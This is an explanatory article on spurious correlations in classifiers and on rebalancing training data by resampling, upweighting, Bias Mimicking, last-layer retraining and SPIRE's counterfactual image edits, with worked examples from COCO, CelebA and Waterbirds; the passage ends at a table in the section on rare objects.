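# Rebalancing training data across main and spurious features without creating new shortcuts

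## Spurious features, groups and balanced data

An image classifier learns to recognise an object from labelled photographs, and training rewards it for using anything in those photographs that helps predict the label. This often includes other things that tend to appear with the object. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, trained a network to detect tennis rackets on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs in which annotators have outlined the objects. The network found 86.6% of the rackets when a person was also in the picture and 41.2% when there was none. All of its false alarms came from pictures with people in them. When the researchers covered the people in photographs with both a person and a racket, the network's answer changed 63% of the time, although the racket was still there. Rebalancing methods address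 this problem by changing the training data so that rackets are no longer associated with people.

That network was small by current standards, but newer and larger models have the same weakness. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared model scores on COCO objects beside their usual companions with scores on objects beside unusual ones, and found gaps of 5.4 to 11.0 points. A larger network narrowed the gap but did not close it. More training data did not help in the one direct comparison, where the gap was 9.5 points for CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, and 11.0 for OpenCLIP, trained on 2 billion. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that accept images. It started with 50 yes-or-no questions for which the scene suggested the right answer, then kept the images but asked about different objects, so that the scene suggested the wrong answer.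 For example, a question might ask about a vehicle that was present on a baseball field, or a sheep in a rural scene that held only a cow. GPT-5's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from a perfect 100 to about 61. The test is small, and the new objects may also be harder to see, so the scene may not explain the whole drop.

### Features, shortcuts and groups

The main feature, here the racket, is the property that the classifier should detect and that determines the label. A spurious feature, here the person, is a property that correlates with the label in training but that the model should not rely on. A shortcut is a decision rule that the model has learned from a spurious feature or from an artifact, meaning a visible trace of editing or generation. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) also distinguishes correlations in the data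 from the shortcuts a model learns. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. In a classifier of land birds and water birds, the background is spurious if the aim is to recognise the bird, but relevant if the aim is to recognise the habitat.

*UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, counts an attribute A as spuriously correlated with a label Y in the data when P(Y | A) differs from P(Y), and notes that a trained model may exploit only some of these attributes. Plumb and colleagues found evidence of this when they built training sets around 13 pairs of objects and varied the strength of the correlation. For 5 of the pairs, the model lost little or no accuracy even when the correlation was almost perfect. A model can also rely on an attribute that is nearly uncorrelated with the label. A person appears in 54% of COCO's toothbrush photographs and in 54% of all its photographs,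 yet the model relied on people to detect toothbrushes. Rebalancing removes a correlation, so it is less useful when the model's reliance has another cause.

A group is the set of examples that have the same main and spurious feature values. One main feature and one spurious feature, each with two possible values, give four groups. The dataset below has 200 photographs.

| Group | Racket | Person | Images | Rule "person means racket" |
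|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | yes | yes | 90 | right |
| Just Main | yes | no | 10 | wrong |
| Just Spurious | no | yes | 10 | wrong |
| Neither | no | no | 90 | right |

The rule is right on 180 of the 200 images, or 90%, even though it ignores what a racket looks like. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error on the data as collected, so it favours this rule. If each group has 50 images instead, the rule is right on 100 of the 200, which is no better than chance.

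Trained networks can come very close to this caricature. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), uncorrected classifiers averaged about 50% accuracy across the groups and almost 0% in the worst one, because they were nearly perfect on groups where the shortcut worked and failed on the rest.

### Three meanings of balance

"Balanced data" can mean equal class sizes, independence of the label and the spurious feature, or equal group sizes. A model can still learn the shortcut when class sizes are equal, because the spurious feature may still predict the label.

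Of the 200 photographs, for example, 100 contain a racket and 100 contain a person, but a person appears in 90% of the racket pictures and only 10% of the others. A real case is MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that a model must label as contradiction, entailment or neutral. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that each class makes up a third of the training examples. However, 76.1% of the pairs whose second sentence contains a negation word such as "never" are contradictions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, therefore treat class imbalance, attribute imbalance and spurious correlation as separate problems, though a dataset may have more than one of them.

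Independence means that P(Main | Spurious) = P(Main), so the presence of a person does not change the odds of a racket. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* that balancing only the classes or only the spurious attribute does not produce independence, and that one has to balance the two jointly. They define this as weighting each example by P(Y)P(Z) / P(Y,Z), where Y is the label and Z the spurious attribute. In the small dataset, an image from Both gets a weight of 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56, and an image from Just Main gets 0.25/0.05, or 5. Every group then has a total weight of 50.

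Equal group sizes guarantee that the classes are the same size and that the main and spurious features are independent, but the features can be independent without equal group sizes. In a set of 1,000 photographs, for example, 20 might show a racket, with a person in half of those 20 and in half of the other 980. The four groups then have 10, 10, 490 and 490 photographs, but knowing whether a photograph includes a person doesn't help predict whether it shows a racket.

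Checking for independence takes only one comparison: whether the spurious feature is equally common in each class. Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2022), in *Bias Mimicking*, give the proof for any number of classes, and with two it is short. Suppose that P(Spurious | Main) and P(Spurious | not Main) both equal some rate q above zero. By the law of total probability,

P(Spurious) = q × P(Main) + q × P(not Main) = q.

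Bayes' rule then gives

P(Main | Spurious) = P(Spurious | Main) × P(Main) / P(Spurious) = q × P(Main) / q = P(Main).

The same steps with 1 − q in place of q cover the pictures without a person. Conversely, if the two features are independent, both class rates equal P(Spurious), so they are equal to each other. Equal rates across classes are therefore equivalent to independence. This condition does not determine the class sizes or the value of q, so anyone who rebalances a dataset has to choose both.

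### The balanced distribution

Plumb and colleagues use what they call the balanced distribution, which keeps P(Main) unchanged and sets P(Spurious | Main) = P(Spurious | not Main) = 0.5.

They keep P(Main), the share of pictures with a racket, unchanged because it strongly affects how a model trades accuracy on those pictures against accuracy on pictures without a racket, but does not lead the model to rely on people. Changing this share would alter the task, which the repair does not require.

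The choice of 0.5 is less obvious, since one could instead keep the overall frequency of the spurious feature, as the weights of Schrouff and colleagues do. Plumb and colleagues defend 0.5 with the example of forks and dining tables in COCO. A table appears in only about 10% of all photographs but in 76% of those with a fork, so forks with a table outnumber forks without one by roughly 3 to 1. Lowering the rate among fork photographs to 10% would change this ratio to 1 to 9, and the originally smaller group would dominate by a wider margin. A rate of 0.5 gives the two groups equal importance. It is a cautious default, and somebody who knew how often forks would appear on tables in actual use could reasonably prefer that figure.

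The balanced distribution also does not invert the correlation. At 0.5, the presence of a person does not help predict whether there is a racket. If most rackets in the training data appeared without people, training would penalize reliance on the old shortcut, but the absence of a person would then predict a racket.

For the 200 photographs, the result is 50 in each group. COCO's figures are more lopsided. About 3% of its photographs contain a racket, 54% contain a person, and 99% of the racket photographs contain a person. These percentages give roughly the following counts per 10,000 photographs.

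| Group | As collected | Balanced distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 297 | 150 |
| Just Main | 3 | 150 |
| Just Spurious | 5,103 | 4,850 |
| Neither | 4,597 | 4,850 |

Most of the difficulty is in the row for rackets without people. They have to become about fifty times as common relative to the rest, and the original data contain very few of them.

### Measures of accuracy

A model that follows a shortcut can still have high average accuracy. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a network on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. On test images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% in its worst group. On the training images, it was at least 99.9% accurate in every group, so the researchers could see the failure only by splitting the test results by group.

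The table gives the usual measures, first for the rule "person means racket" on the 200 photographs and then for the COCO racket detector. The detector's accuracy is 99.5% in Just Spurious and about 100% in Neither. Its first three entries in the table follow from the group accuracies and the rounded frequencies above.

| Measure | What it is | Rule | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | accuracy on the data as collected | 90% | 99.3% |
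| Balanced accuracy | accuracy on the balanced distribution | 50% | 98.7% |
| Average group accuracy | plain mean over the four groups | 50% | 81.8% |
| Worst-group accuracy | accuracy in the group where the model does worst | 0% | 41.2% |
| Recall gap | Both minus Just Main | 100 points | 45.4 points |
| Hallucination gap | Neither minus Just Spurious | 100 points | 0.5 points |

Yang and colleagues use the name "adjusted accuracy" for accuracy on data with equal groups, which is the same quantity as average group accuracy.

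The detector scores 98.7% even on the balanced distribution, because 97% of those photographs contain no racket and it is nearly always right about them. For rare objects, Plumb and colleagues therefore report average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. The hallucination gap of half a point is misleadingly small, because the Just Spurious group is so large that about 40% of the detector's errors on the original data come from it.

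A gap can also close because accuracy falls in the favoured groups. Gairola and colleagues observed this with Mosaic, a form of data augmentation that stitches images together. For one object detector, it cut the gap between usual and unusual combinations of objects from 9.2 points to 6.4, but average precision on COCO as a whole fell from 51.8 to 45.8. A smaller gap is an improvement only if accuracy on the disadvantaged groups has risen. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy trades off against worst-case precision, so a method can improve one while worsening the other.

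Plumb and colleagues compute all of these measures on unedited photographs. A model trained on edited photographs might otherwise score well by recognising the edits.

### How a repair can fail

Suppose someone fills the Just Main group by taking photographs from Both and covering each person with a grey box. The new pictures weaken the link between people and rackets, but every grey box in the training set now appears with a racket. Since P(Main | grey box) = 1.0, the model can learn to use the box as a new shortcut for predicting rackets.

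On the racket data, SPIRE, the method of Plumb and colleagues, covers the racket in as many pictures as the person. Half of the boxes then accompany a visible racket, so the box alone does not predict the label, but it still does in combination with the person. If a picture from Both has a box and a visible person, the box must be hiding the racket; if it has a box and no visible person, the racket is still there. This is a joint cue, a combination of artifact and spurious feature that predicts the label although the artifact alone does not. Its presence in the data does not prove that a network will use it, just as the correlation between people and rackets did not.

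Balancing on one spurious feature may leave others correlated with the label, even if it introduces no new shortcut. Photographs of rackets, for example, tend to show tennis courts as well as players, and balancing on people does not in itself remove the correlation with courts. Schrouff and colleagues constructed a similar case with handwritten digits, where the task was to tell whether a digit was smaller or larger than 5. A strip of red or blue noise at the top of each image correlated with the label. After training on those images, worst-group accuracy was 38.0% on test data without the correlation, and joint balancing on the colour raised it to 83.6%. When the researchers added a green cross whose position also varied with the label, and again balanced only on the colour, worst-group accuracy was 55.5%. The experiment does not show whether balancing on the colour made the network rely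 more on the cross or left that reliance unchanged.

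## The case for resampling the data already collected

Resampling changes how often each existing example appears in training, or how much it counts. It can make the label and the spurious feature independent without adding edited images, so the model has no grey box to use as a shortcut. Anyone with group labels can add it in a few lines of code without changing the network.

There is a theoretical reason to expect resampling to work. In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) considered a label (here, whether an image contains a racket) and a spurious feature (whether it contains a person) that are correlated although neither causes the other. They assumed that the label affects only part of the image, such as the pixels showing the racket, and that a model can recover this part from the whole. They proved that if the label and the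 spurious feature are independent, the best possible classifier uses only that part. Its expected loss also stays the same however often rackets and people appear together, as long as the overall share of rackets does not change.

### Undersampling, oversampling and upweighting

Suppose a classifier has to detect blond hair in 200 portraits, and the spurious feature is being a woman. The blond portraits show 90 women and 10 men, and the dark-haired ones show 40 women and 60 men. The table gives the number of images per group after undersampling and oversampling, and the total weight per group after upweighting.

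| Group | Collected | Undersampling | Oversampling | Upweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women (Both) | 90 | 10 | 90 | 65 |
| Blond men (Just Main) | 10 | 10 | 90 | 35 |
| Dark-haired women (Just Spurious) | 40 | 10 | 90 | 65 |
| Dark-haired men (Neither) | 60 | 10 | 90 | 35 |
| Total | 200 | 40 | 360 | 200 |

Undersampling discards images at random until every group is the size of the smallest. Here it keeps 40 of the 200 images. Drawing a new sample for each pass through the data recovers some of the variety, but the same 10 blond men appear in every draw.

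Oversampling repeats images until every group is as large as the largest one, so each blond man appears nine times. A large network may then memorise those 10 faces instead of learning what blond hair looks like on men.

Upweighting keeps each image once and multiplies its loss by the joint-balancing weight that Schrouff and colleagues use. For label y and spurious feature value s, this is

w(y,s) = P(y)P(s) / P(y,s).

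A blond man gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.35 / 0.05 = 3.5, and a blond woman gets 0.5 × 0.65 / 0.45, or about 0.72. Women then make up 65% of the weight in both classes. Using 1 / P(y,s) instead would give the four groups equal total weight.

The formula works because the group frequencies cancel. If L(y,s) is the average loss in a group, the weighted loss on the collected data is

Σ P(y,s) × w(y,s) × L(y,s) = Σ P(y)P(s) × L(y,s),

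which is the ordinary loss on data where y and s are independent. This requires some examples of every combination, since P(y,s) would otherwise be zero. Makar and colleagues also warn that weighting alone gives high variance. In the example, 10 men carry 17.5% of the total weight, so the result depends heavily on which 10 men they are. Large weights can make training unstable as well. On one benchmark, Qraitem and colleagues could not get upweighting to train properly at the learning rate they used for the other methods, and had to reduce it from 0.1 to 0.0001.

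### Bias Mimicking

Qraitem and colleagues designed Bias Mimicking to use all the images without repeating or weighting any of them. Independence requires only that the spurious feature is equally common in every class, so the method can use each class's rate in turn. For each class, it builds a dataset that keeps all of that class's images and discards images from the other classes until each has the same mix of women and men.

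A linear program decides how many images to keep. In the dataset built around blond hair, 90% of the dark-haired people must be women. If k₁ is the number of dark-haired women kept and k₂ the number of dark-haired men, the program maximises k₁ + k₂ subject to

k₁ ≤ 40, k₂ ≤ 60 and k₁ / (k₁ + k₂) = 0.9.

The women run out first, so the largest possible total is 40 / 0.9, or about 44, with 40 women and 4 men. In the dataset built around dark hair, 60% of the blond people must be men. Only 10 blond men are available, so the total is at most 10 / 0.6, or about 17.

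| Dataset | Blond women | Blond men | Dark-haired women | Dark-haired men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built around blond hair | 90 | 10 | 40 | 4 | 144 |
| Built around dark hair | 7 | 10 | 40 | 60 | 117 |

Each of the 200 images is in at least one of the two datasets, and within each dataset sex is independent of hair colour apart from rounding. Keeping as many images as possible matters. When the researchers kept only a quarter of the images the program allowed, average group accuracy fell from 79.7% to 76.7% on one task and from 90.8% to 89.9% on another.

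Merging the two datasets would repeat some images and bring back part of the correlation, since 83% of the blond people would be women, compared with 56% of the dark-haired people. The method therefore trains one shared network with a separate yes-or-no output (a "head") for each class. The blond head learns only from the first dataset and the dark-haired head only from the second. Together, the two heads have no more parameters than an ordinary final layer.

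The scores of the two heads are not directly comparable, because each head learned from a different mix of classes. A final head that chooses among all the classes therefore makes the predictions. It trains on the original, unbalanced data, but its gradients do not reach the shared network, so training it cannot reintroduce the old correlation there. The final head can still relearn a little of that correlation. On the blond hair task, balancing the data for this last step raised accuracy in the minority groups from 87.1% to as much as 87.9%, and the researchers recommend oversampling when training the final head.

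They tested the method on four benchmarks. Two use UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, with sex as the label and age or race as the spurious feature. The third uses CelebA, which contains celebrity photographs, with hair colour as the label and sex as the spurious feature. The fourth, CIFAR-S, has ten classes of object, each with 95% of its images in colour or 95% in grey. The table gives accuracy in the minority groups, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Group DRO, one of the comparison methods, concentrates training on the groups with the highest loss.

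| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Undersampling | Group DRO | Bias Mimicking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, age | 47.1% | 69.8% | 75.9% | 79.1% |
| UTKFace, race | 80.8% | 89.3% | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| CelebA, blond hair | 66.3% | 88.5% | 89.4% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-S | 82.8% | 83.7% | 88.0% | 91.1% |
| Average | 69.2% | 82.8% | 85.8% | 87.0% |

Bias Mimicking had the highest average of the nine methods compared. Plain undersampling did slightly better on CelebA, which is large and fairly easy, but much worse on CIFAR-S and on UTKFace with age.

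Training on only one of the two datasets favoured the class whose images that dataset kept. On UTKFace with race, either dataset alone gave an average group accuracy of about 88%, and the two together gave 90.8%. On CelebA, however, one of the datasets did as well alone as both did together.

Inexact mimicking, which moves the class mixtures only part of the way towards each other, gave only part of the benefit on the three face tasks. Accuracy was highest with exact mimicking and fell as the match became worse, with the fastest drop in the minority groups.

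### Why discarding data can help

Research from 2020 to 2022 found that discarding 80% of a dataset can raise worst-group accuracy, even though more data normally reduce error. It also found that upweighting the full dataset may not improve worst-group accuracy.

A large network can rely on a shortcut and still fit every training image by memorising the ones that contradict it. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of increasing width to detect blond hair in CelebA, weighting the groups equally. The narrowest network was wrong on 25.6% of test images in its worst group. The widest networks made no training errors but were wrong on more than 60% of test images in their worst group.

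Their explanation is that training favours the solution that requires the least memorisation. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 images fit the shortcut and 20 contradict it, and that the main feature is hard to make out in 5% of all images. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorise the 20 exceptions, while one that uses the main feature has to memorise about 50 hard images, so training favours the shortcut. After undersampling to 20 images that fit the shortcut and 20 that contradict it, the shortcut still requires memorising 20 images, but the main feature requires memorising only about 2.

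Upweighting does not change this comparison. The researchers proved this for a linear classifier that can separate the training data perfectly. Training such a classifier without regularisation leads to the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest training points. Upweighting an example multiplies its loss by a positive number but does not move the example, so the boundary stays where it is, whereas removing the example can move the boundary.

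Undersampling CelebA left only 3.4% of the images, because fewer than 1% show blond men. A large network trained on those images had a worst-group error of 15.1%. The best upweighted network was a small one trained on all the data. Its worst-group error was 25.6%, though its average error was almost the same as the large network's.

Upweighting does better with early stopping or strong regularisation, which limit memorisation. Idrissi and colleagues tuned several methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Worst-group accuracy averaged 78.8% with undersampling, 78.4% with sampling equally often from each group, and 73.5% with ordinary training. Without early stopping and strong regularisation, undersampling lost 1.5 points and equal sampling lost 12. Even successful runs of equal sampling partly resembled undersampling. On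 CelebA, the best run stopped so early that it had seen only about 44% of the majority images.

MultiNLI was an exception, with group DRO reaching 78.0% and undersampling 68.9%. Negation words occur in only about 7% of the sentence pairs, so the shortcut helps with few of them, but equalising the group sizes leaves only about 9,100 of the 206,000 pairs. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that losing so much data cancelled the gain from removing a mild correlation.

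*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) proposed a different explanation, based on extreme values. In one dimension, the maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between the outermost points of the two classes, and a larger sample usually contains more extreme points. The highest of 10,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is typically about 3.9, and the highest of 100 draws about 2.5. If one class has 10,000 examples and the other 100, the boundary therefore shifts about 0.7 standard deviations towards the smaller class. Equal sample sizes remove this shift. When the groups rather than the classes are unequal, the boundary tilts towards the spurious feature.

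The argument depends on how the data is distributed. If the distribution is uniform, large and small samples have nearly the same extreme values, so discarding examples does not help. Chaudhuri and colleagues found that the main features of a network trained on Waterbirds had tails. Refitting the network's final layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy from 63% to 88%. On CelebA, the same step raised worst-group accuracy from 36% to 83% but lowered average accuracy from 95% to 91%. These results are consistent with the theory, but also with other explanations.

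Resampling remains competitive with newer, more complicated methods. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared undersampling and oversampling with 15 more complex methods on clinical notes and hate speech. In each training set, the label was correlated with the source of the text, and the test data reversed this correlation. Worst-group accuracy averaged 0.57 for ordinary training, 0.64 for oversampling and 0.65 for undersampling. The best of the other methods, which also uses balanced sampling, reached 0.62. The comparison covers only text and one binary spurious feature at a time, but it used the same tuning procedure for all the methods.

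### Retraining only the last layer

The main drawback of undersampling is that the network learns from fewer images. Last-layer retraining largely avoids this by first training the network on all the data, then refitting only its final linear layer, usually on a small balanced set.

Resampling can work only if the network has learned the main feature despite relying on the spurious one. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) showed that this was true on Waterbirds. The network's worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% when the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey. For a second network, trained with no birds on the "wrong" background, the figures were 38.4% and 94.6%. Both networks could recognise the birds, but their final layers gave too much weight to the background.

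Later researchers found that retraining the last layer could help even when the new data were as unbalanced as the original training set, which suggested that retraining had some benefit beyond balancing. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues tested this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (December 2025). They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the original training data and the last-layer data, while keeping the amount of data fixed. Retraining gave a clear gain only when the last-layer data were better balanced than the original data. Worst-group accuracy was also close to that of a network trained in the ordinary way on data with the same ratio as the last-layer data.

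They conclude that the benefit comes mainly from better group balance. Some methods improve balance without group labels, for example by giving more weight to examples that a first network gets wrong, many of which belong to minority groups. MultiNLI was again an exception: accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, so equal groups are not always the best target.

The same experiments count against the idea that maximum-margin theory explains last-layer retraining. Even after ten times the usual number of training steps, the final layer had not reached the maximum-margin solution, and a group's margin poorly predicted its accuracy. The evidence that undersampling works is stronger than the evidence for either theory of why it works. Hill and colleagues also found that undersampling was more stable in practice. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy dropped sharply during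 training when they balanced the groups by oversampling or upweighting instead.

### Features without labels

Resampling can balance only labelled features, and few datasets have labels for everything that might become a shortcut. Labels also matter for choosing a model. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy, without using group labels, the worst-group accuracy of undersampling fell by 10.4 points.

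Image editing also requires someone to know which object to remove. Last-layer retraining reduces the number of labels needed, because only the small second set has to be balanced. Two methods from 2026 need no group labels for the training set.

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, blurs each training image and checks whether a fully trained network changes its answer. Blurring should change the answer less often for images that fit the shortcut than for images the network has memorised. On Waterbirds, it changed the answer for about 70% of the minority images, but for only 7.3% and 3.5% of the images in the two majority groups. Most of the images flagged as minority this way still came from the majority groups, because those groups are much larger. Rebalancing with the inferred groups still raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using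 the true groups. The result is promising, but it comes from one dataset and a single training run.

Many earlier methods look for minority examples among images with a high training loss. Mislabelled images also have a high loss, so these methods may give extra weight to errors. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, instead use a small validation set with correct labels and known groups. They first combine its groups into a reference set that favours the minority groups. Within each class, they then match the training distribution to the reference distribution so that the matched images differ as little as possible overall in a network's features. This gives every training image a score f, which is higher if adding weight to that image would increase the difference between the two distributions.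 The image's new weight is proportional to exp(−f/τ), where τ controls how much the weights differ. The paper reports better worst-group accuracy than earlier methods, including when the label errors are concentrated in minority groups.

These methods answer the objection only in part. Jo and colleagues' method still requires someone to choose the spurious feature and label it in the validation set. Kumar's method does not, but he tested it on a dataset with one dominant shortcut. Labelling everything would not be enough either, because each additional two-valued feature doubles the number of groups, and the rarest group limits how much data undersampling can keep. Tan and colleagues describe this as a serious obstacle in clinical data, where a feature may have hundreds of rare categories.

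Resampling also cannot supply examples that nobody has collected. If the 200 portraits included no blond men, the upweighting formula would divide by zero, and the Bias Mimicking dataset built around dark hair could not include any blond people. In COCO, only about 3 photographs in 10,000 show a racket without a person, so equalising the four groups by undersampling would keep about 12 photographs. Oversampling or upweighting would make those 3 count as much as the 297 that show a racket with a person. If all 3 happened to show a racket lying on grass, the model could learn grass as a new shortcut, even though every photograph was real.

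## The case for adding edited images and balancing their artifacts

Editing can supply the photographs that resampling lacks. Plumb and colleagues call an edited copy of a photograph a counterfactual image. For example, covering the person in a photograph from Both leaves a racket on its own, so the copy belongs in Just Main. Removing the racket instead puts the copy in Just Spurious.

SPIRE (Spurious Pattern Identification and REpair) first finds a shortcut, then calculates which edits to make and how many. The primary goal is to move the training data towards the balanced distribution, though not necessarily all the way, because too many edited images could lower accuracy on real ones. The secondary goal is to keep editing artifacts, such as grey boxes, from predicting the label. Earlier methods also trained on edited images, but their edits did not depend on group sizes.

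### Finding a shortcut by hiding an object

SPIRE takes training images from Both, hides the spurious object and counts how often the model's answer changes. When it hides the people in images with rackets, the answer changes 63% of the time. Adding people to images in Just Main would test the same thing, but removing them usually produces more natural images.

The result is one number per pair of objects. This is easier to interpret than a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influenced a single answer. In one of Plumb and colleagues' examples, the map highlighted the racket and the court, suggesting that the network was ignoring the player. But when they removed the player, the network no longer detected the racket.

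Someone still has to decide whether a dependence is spurious. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, ran a similar test on a network that labels every pixel of an image. Removing a plant changed how the network labelled the pot in 50% of cases, which they considered harmless because an empty pot looks rather like a bin. Removing a car changed how it labelled the road in 21% of cases, which would be dangerous in a self-driving car.

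Plumb and colleagues tested about 2,700 pairs of COCO objects, each pair appearing together in at least 25 training images. For 29 pairs, hiding the spurious object changed the model's prediction at least 40% of the time.

The network might be reacting to the grey box rather than to the missing person. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that masking a small part of an image could make convolutional networks, the type used here, give the wrong answer regardless of where the mask was. In the COCO test, however, hiding an object changed the answer only 10% of the time on average, so boxes alone are unlikely to explain rates above 40%. That average covers boxes of all sizes, so it is weaker evidence for large objects such as people. Unedited photographs provide better evidence, because on them the 29 pairs generally showed the accuracy gaps expected from a network that relied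 on the spurious object.

The test is less suited to negative correlations, because few images fall in Both when two objects rarely appear together. It still found a negative correlation between neckties and cats, a kind of pattern that earlier methods had missed.

Researchers can test for false alarms by hiding the main object instead. *SpurLens* (2025) did this with chatbots that accept images, deleting the parts of the input that showed the object. The chatbots were more likely to report the missing object when things that usually appear with it were still in view.

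### Balanced classes

The calculation is simplest when half the images contain the main object and half contain the spurious one. The sizes of all four groups then depend only on p = P(Main | Spurious). Both and Neither each make up p/2 of the data, and Just Main and Just Spurious each make up (1 − p)/2.

If p is above 0.5, Just Main and Just Spurious are too small. SPIRE keeps all the original images and fills these two groups with edited copies. From Both it removes either the person or the racket, and to images in Neither it adds one or the other. It makes each of these four edits with the same probability m. Just Main therefore gains mp/2 from Both and mp/2 from Neither. To make it as large as Both, m has to satisfy

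(1 − p)/2 + mp = p/2,

which gives

m = (2p − 1) / (2p).

In the dataset of 200 photographs, p is 0.9 and m is 0.8/1.8, or 4/9. Each group of 90 therefore supplies 40 copies to each group of 10, which brings each smaller group to 10 + 40 + 40 = 90.

The artifacts are also balanced. Of the 80 grey boxes, 40 hide a person and leave the racket visible, and 40 hide the racket. Of the 80 pasted objects, 40 are rackets and 40 are people. P(Main | grey box) and P(Main | pasted object) are therefore both 0.5, although a model could still use the combination of a box and a person as a cue.

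If p is below 0.5, the images have to move in the opposite direction, from Just Main and Just Spurious to Both and Neither. The corresponding equation is

p/2 + m(1 − p) = (1 − p)/2,

so

m = (p − 0.5) / (p − 1).

For p = 0.1, m is again 4/9 and all four groups again reach 90, but the artifacts now predict the label perfectly. An image in Just Main or Just Spurious contains one of the two objects. Moving it to Both means adding the other, so every picture with a pasted object contains a racket, and P(Main | pasted object) is 1. Moving it to Neither means removing the only one it has, so no picture with a grey box contains a racket, and P(Main | grey box) is 0. Changing the number of edits would not help, because whether an edit adds or removes an object determines the label.

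Plumb and colleagues compare these results with QCEC, their name for the method of Shetty and colleagues. QCEC removes one randomly chosen object from a photograph, fills the gap with plausible background and deletes the object's label. In the comparison, it removes either the racket or the person from every photograph that has at least one of them. The table shows the group sizes and the resulting probabilities.

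| Training data | Both | Just Main | Just Spurious | Neither | P(Main given Spurious) | P(Main given not Spurious) | P(Main given a removed object) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9, collected | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | – |
| p = 0.9, after SPIRE | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| p = 0.9, after QCEC | 90 | 55 | 55 | 110 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| p = 0.1, collected | 10 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | – |
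| p = 0.1, after SPIRE | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| p = 0.1, after QCEC | 10 | 95 | 95 | 190 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

QCEC weakens the correlation in the two datasets but does not make the features independent. When p is 0.1, the Both group has too few pictures, and removing objects cannot add any. Almost all of the edited pictures also lack a racket, so a visible trace of removal would predict that there is no racket.

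Shetty and colleagues removed objects at random so that the network would see other objects without their usual companions, rather than to produce independence. This method doesn't require anyone to name a spurious feature. They tested it on all 80 kinds of object in COCO, checking whether a classifier scored an object higher in a photograph with that object removed than in one that kept the object but lost a companion. This happened in 34% of cases with ordinary training and 32% with random removal.

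A second version of their method penalised the error directly. If S(I − c) is the score for object c after its removal from image I, and S(I − d) is the score for c after the removal of a companion d, the penalty is

max[0, S(I − c) − min S(I − d)],

where the minimum is over all the companions. This reduced the error rate to 25%. On UnRel, a set of real photographs of objects in unusual situations, mean average precision rose from 0.50 to 0.54 with random removal and to 0.52 with the penalty. Random removal can therefore help even though it leaves a correlation in the data.

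### Rare objects

In most real datasets the main object is rare, which makes it impractical to reach the balanced distribution by adding edited images. If 3% of the photographs show a racket, about 97 of every 100 added images must show no racket to keep that share. The editing artifacts would then predict that there is no racket.

Setting P(Spurious | not Main) to 0.5 causes another problem when the spurious object is also rare. For example, SPIRE found that the network used sheep to detect dogs, but only about 1% of COCO's photographs contain sheep. Putting sheep in half of the photographs without dogs would take roughly a hundred edited pictures for every real picture with sheep.

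SPIRE therefore gives up both requirements and aims only for independence. If the correlation is positive, it adds δ images to Just Main by removing the spurious object from images in Both, and another δ to Just Spurious by removing the main object. The value of δ is the smallest positive solution of

Both / (Both + Just Spurious + δ) = (Just Main + δ) / (Just Main + Neither + δ),

where each name stands for the size of that group. The left side is P(Main | Spurious) after the edits, and the right side is P(Main | not Spurious). Cross-multiplying and cancelling terms gives a simpler form:

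Both × Neither = (Just Main + δ) × (Just Spurious + δ).

Suppose that the four groups contain 60, 40, 340 and 560 images. Then

60 × 560 = (40 + δ)(340 + δ),

or δ² + 380δ − 20,000 = 0. The positive solution is (−380 + √224,400) / 2, or about 47.

| | Collected | After SPIRE | Balanced distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Just Main | 40 | 87 | 50 |
| Just Spurious | 340 | 387 | 450 |
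| Neither | 560 | 560 | 450 |
| P(Main given Spurious) | 0.150 | 0.134 | 0.100 |
| P(Main given not Spurious) | 0.067 | 0.134 | 0.100 |

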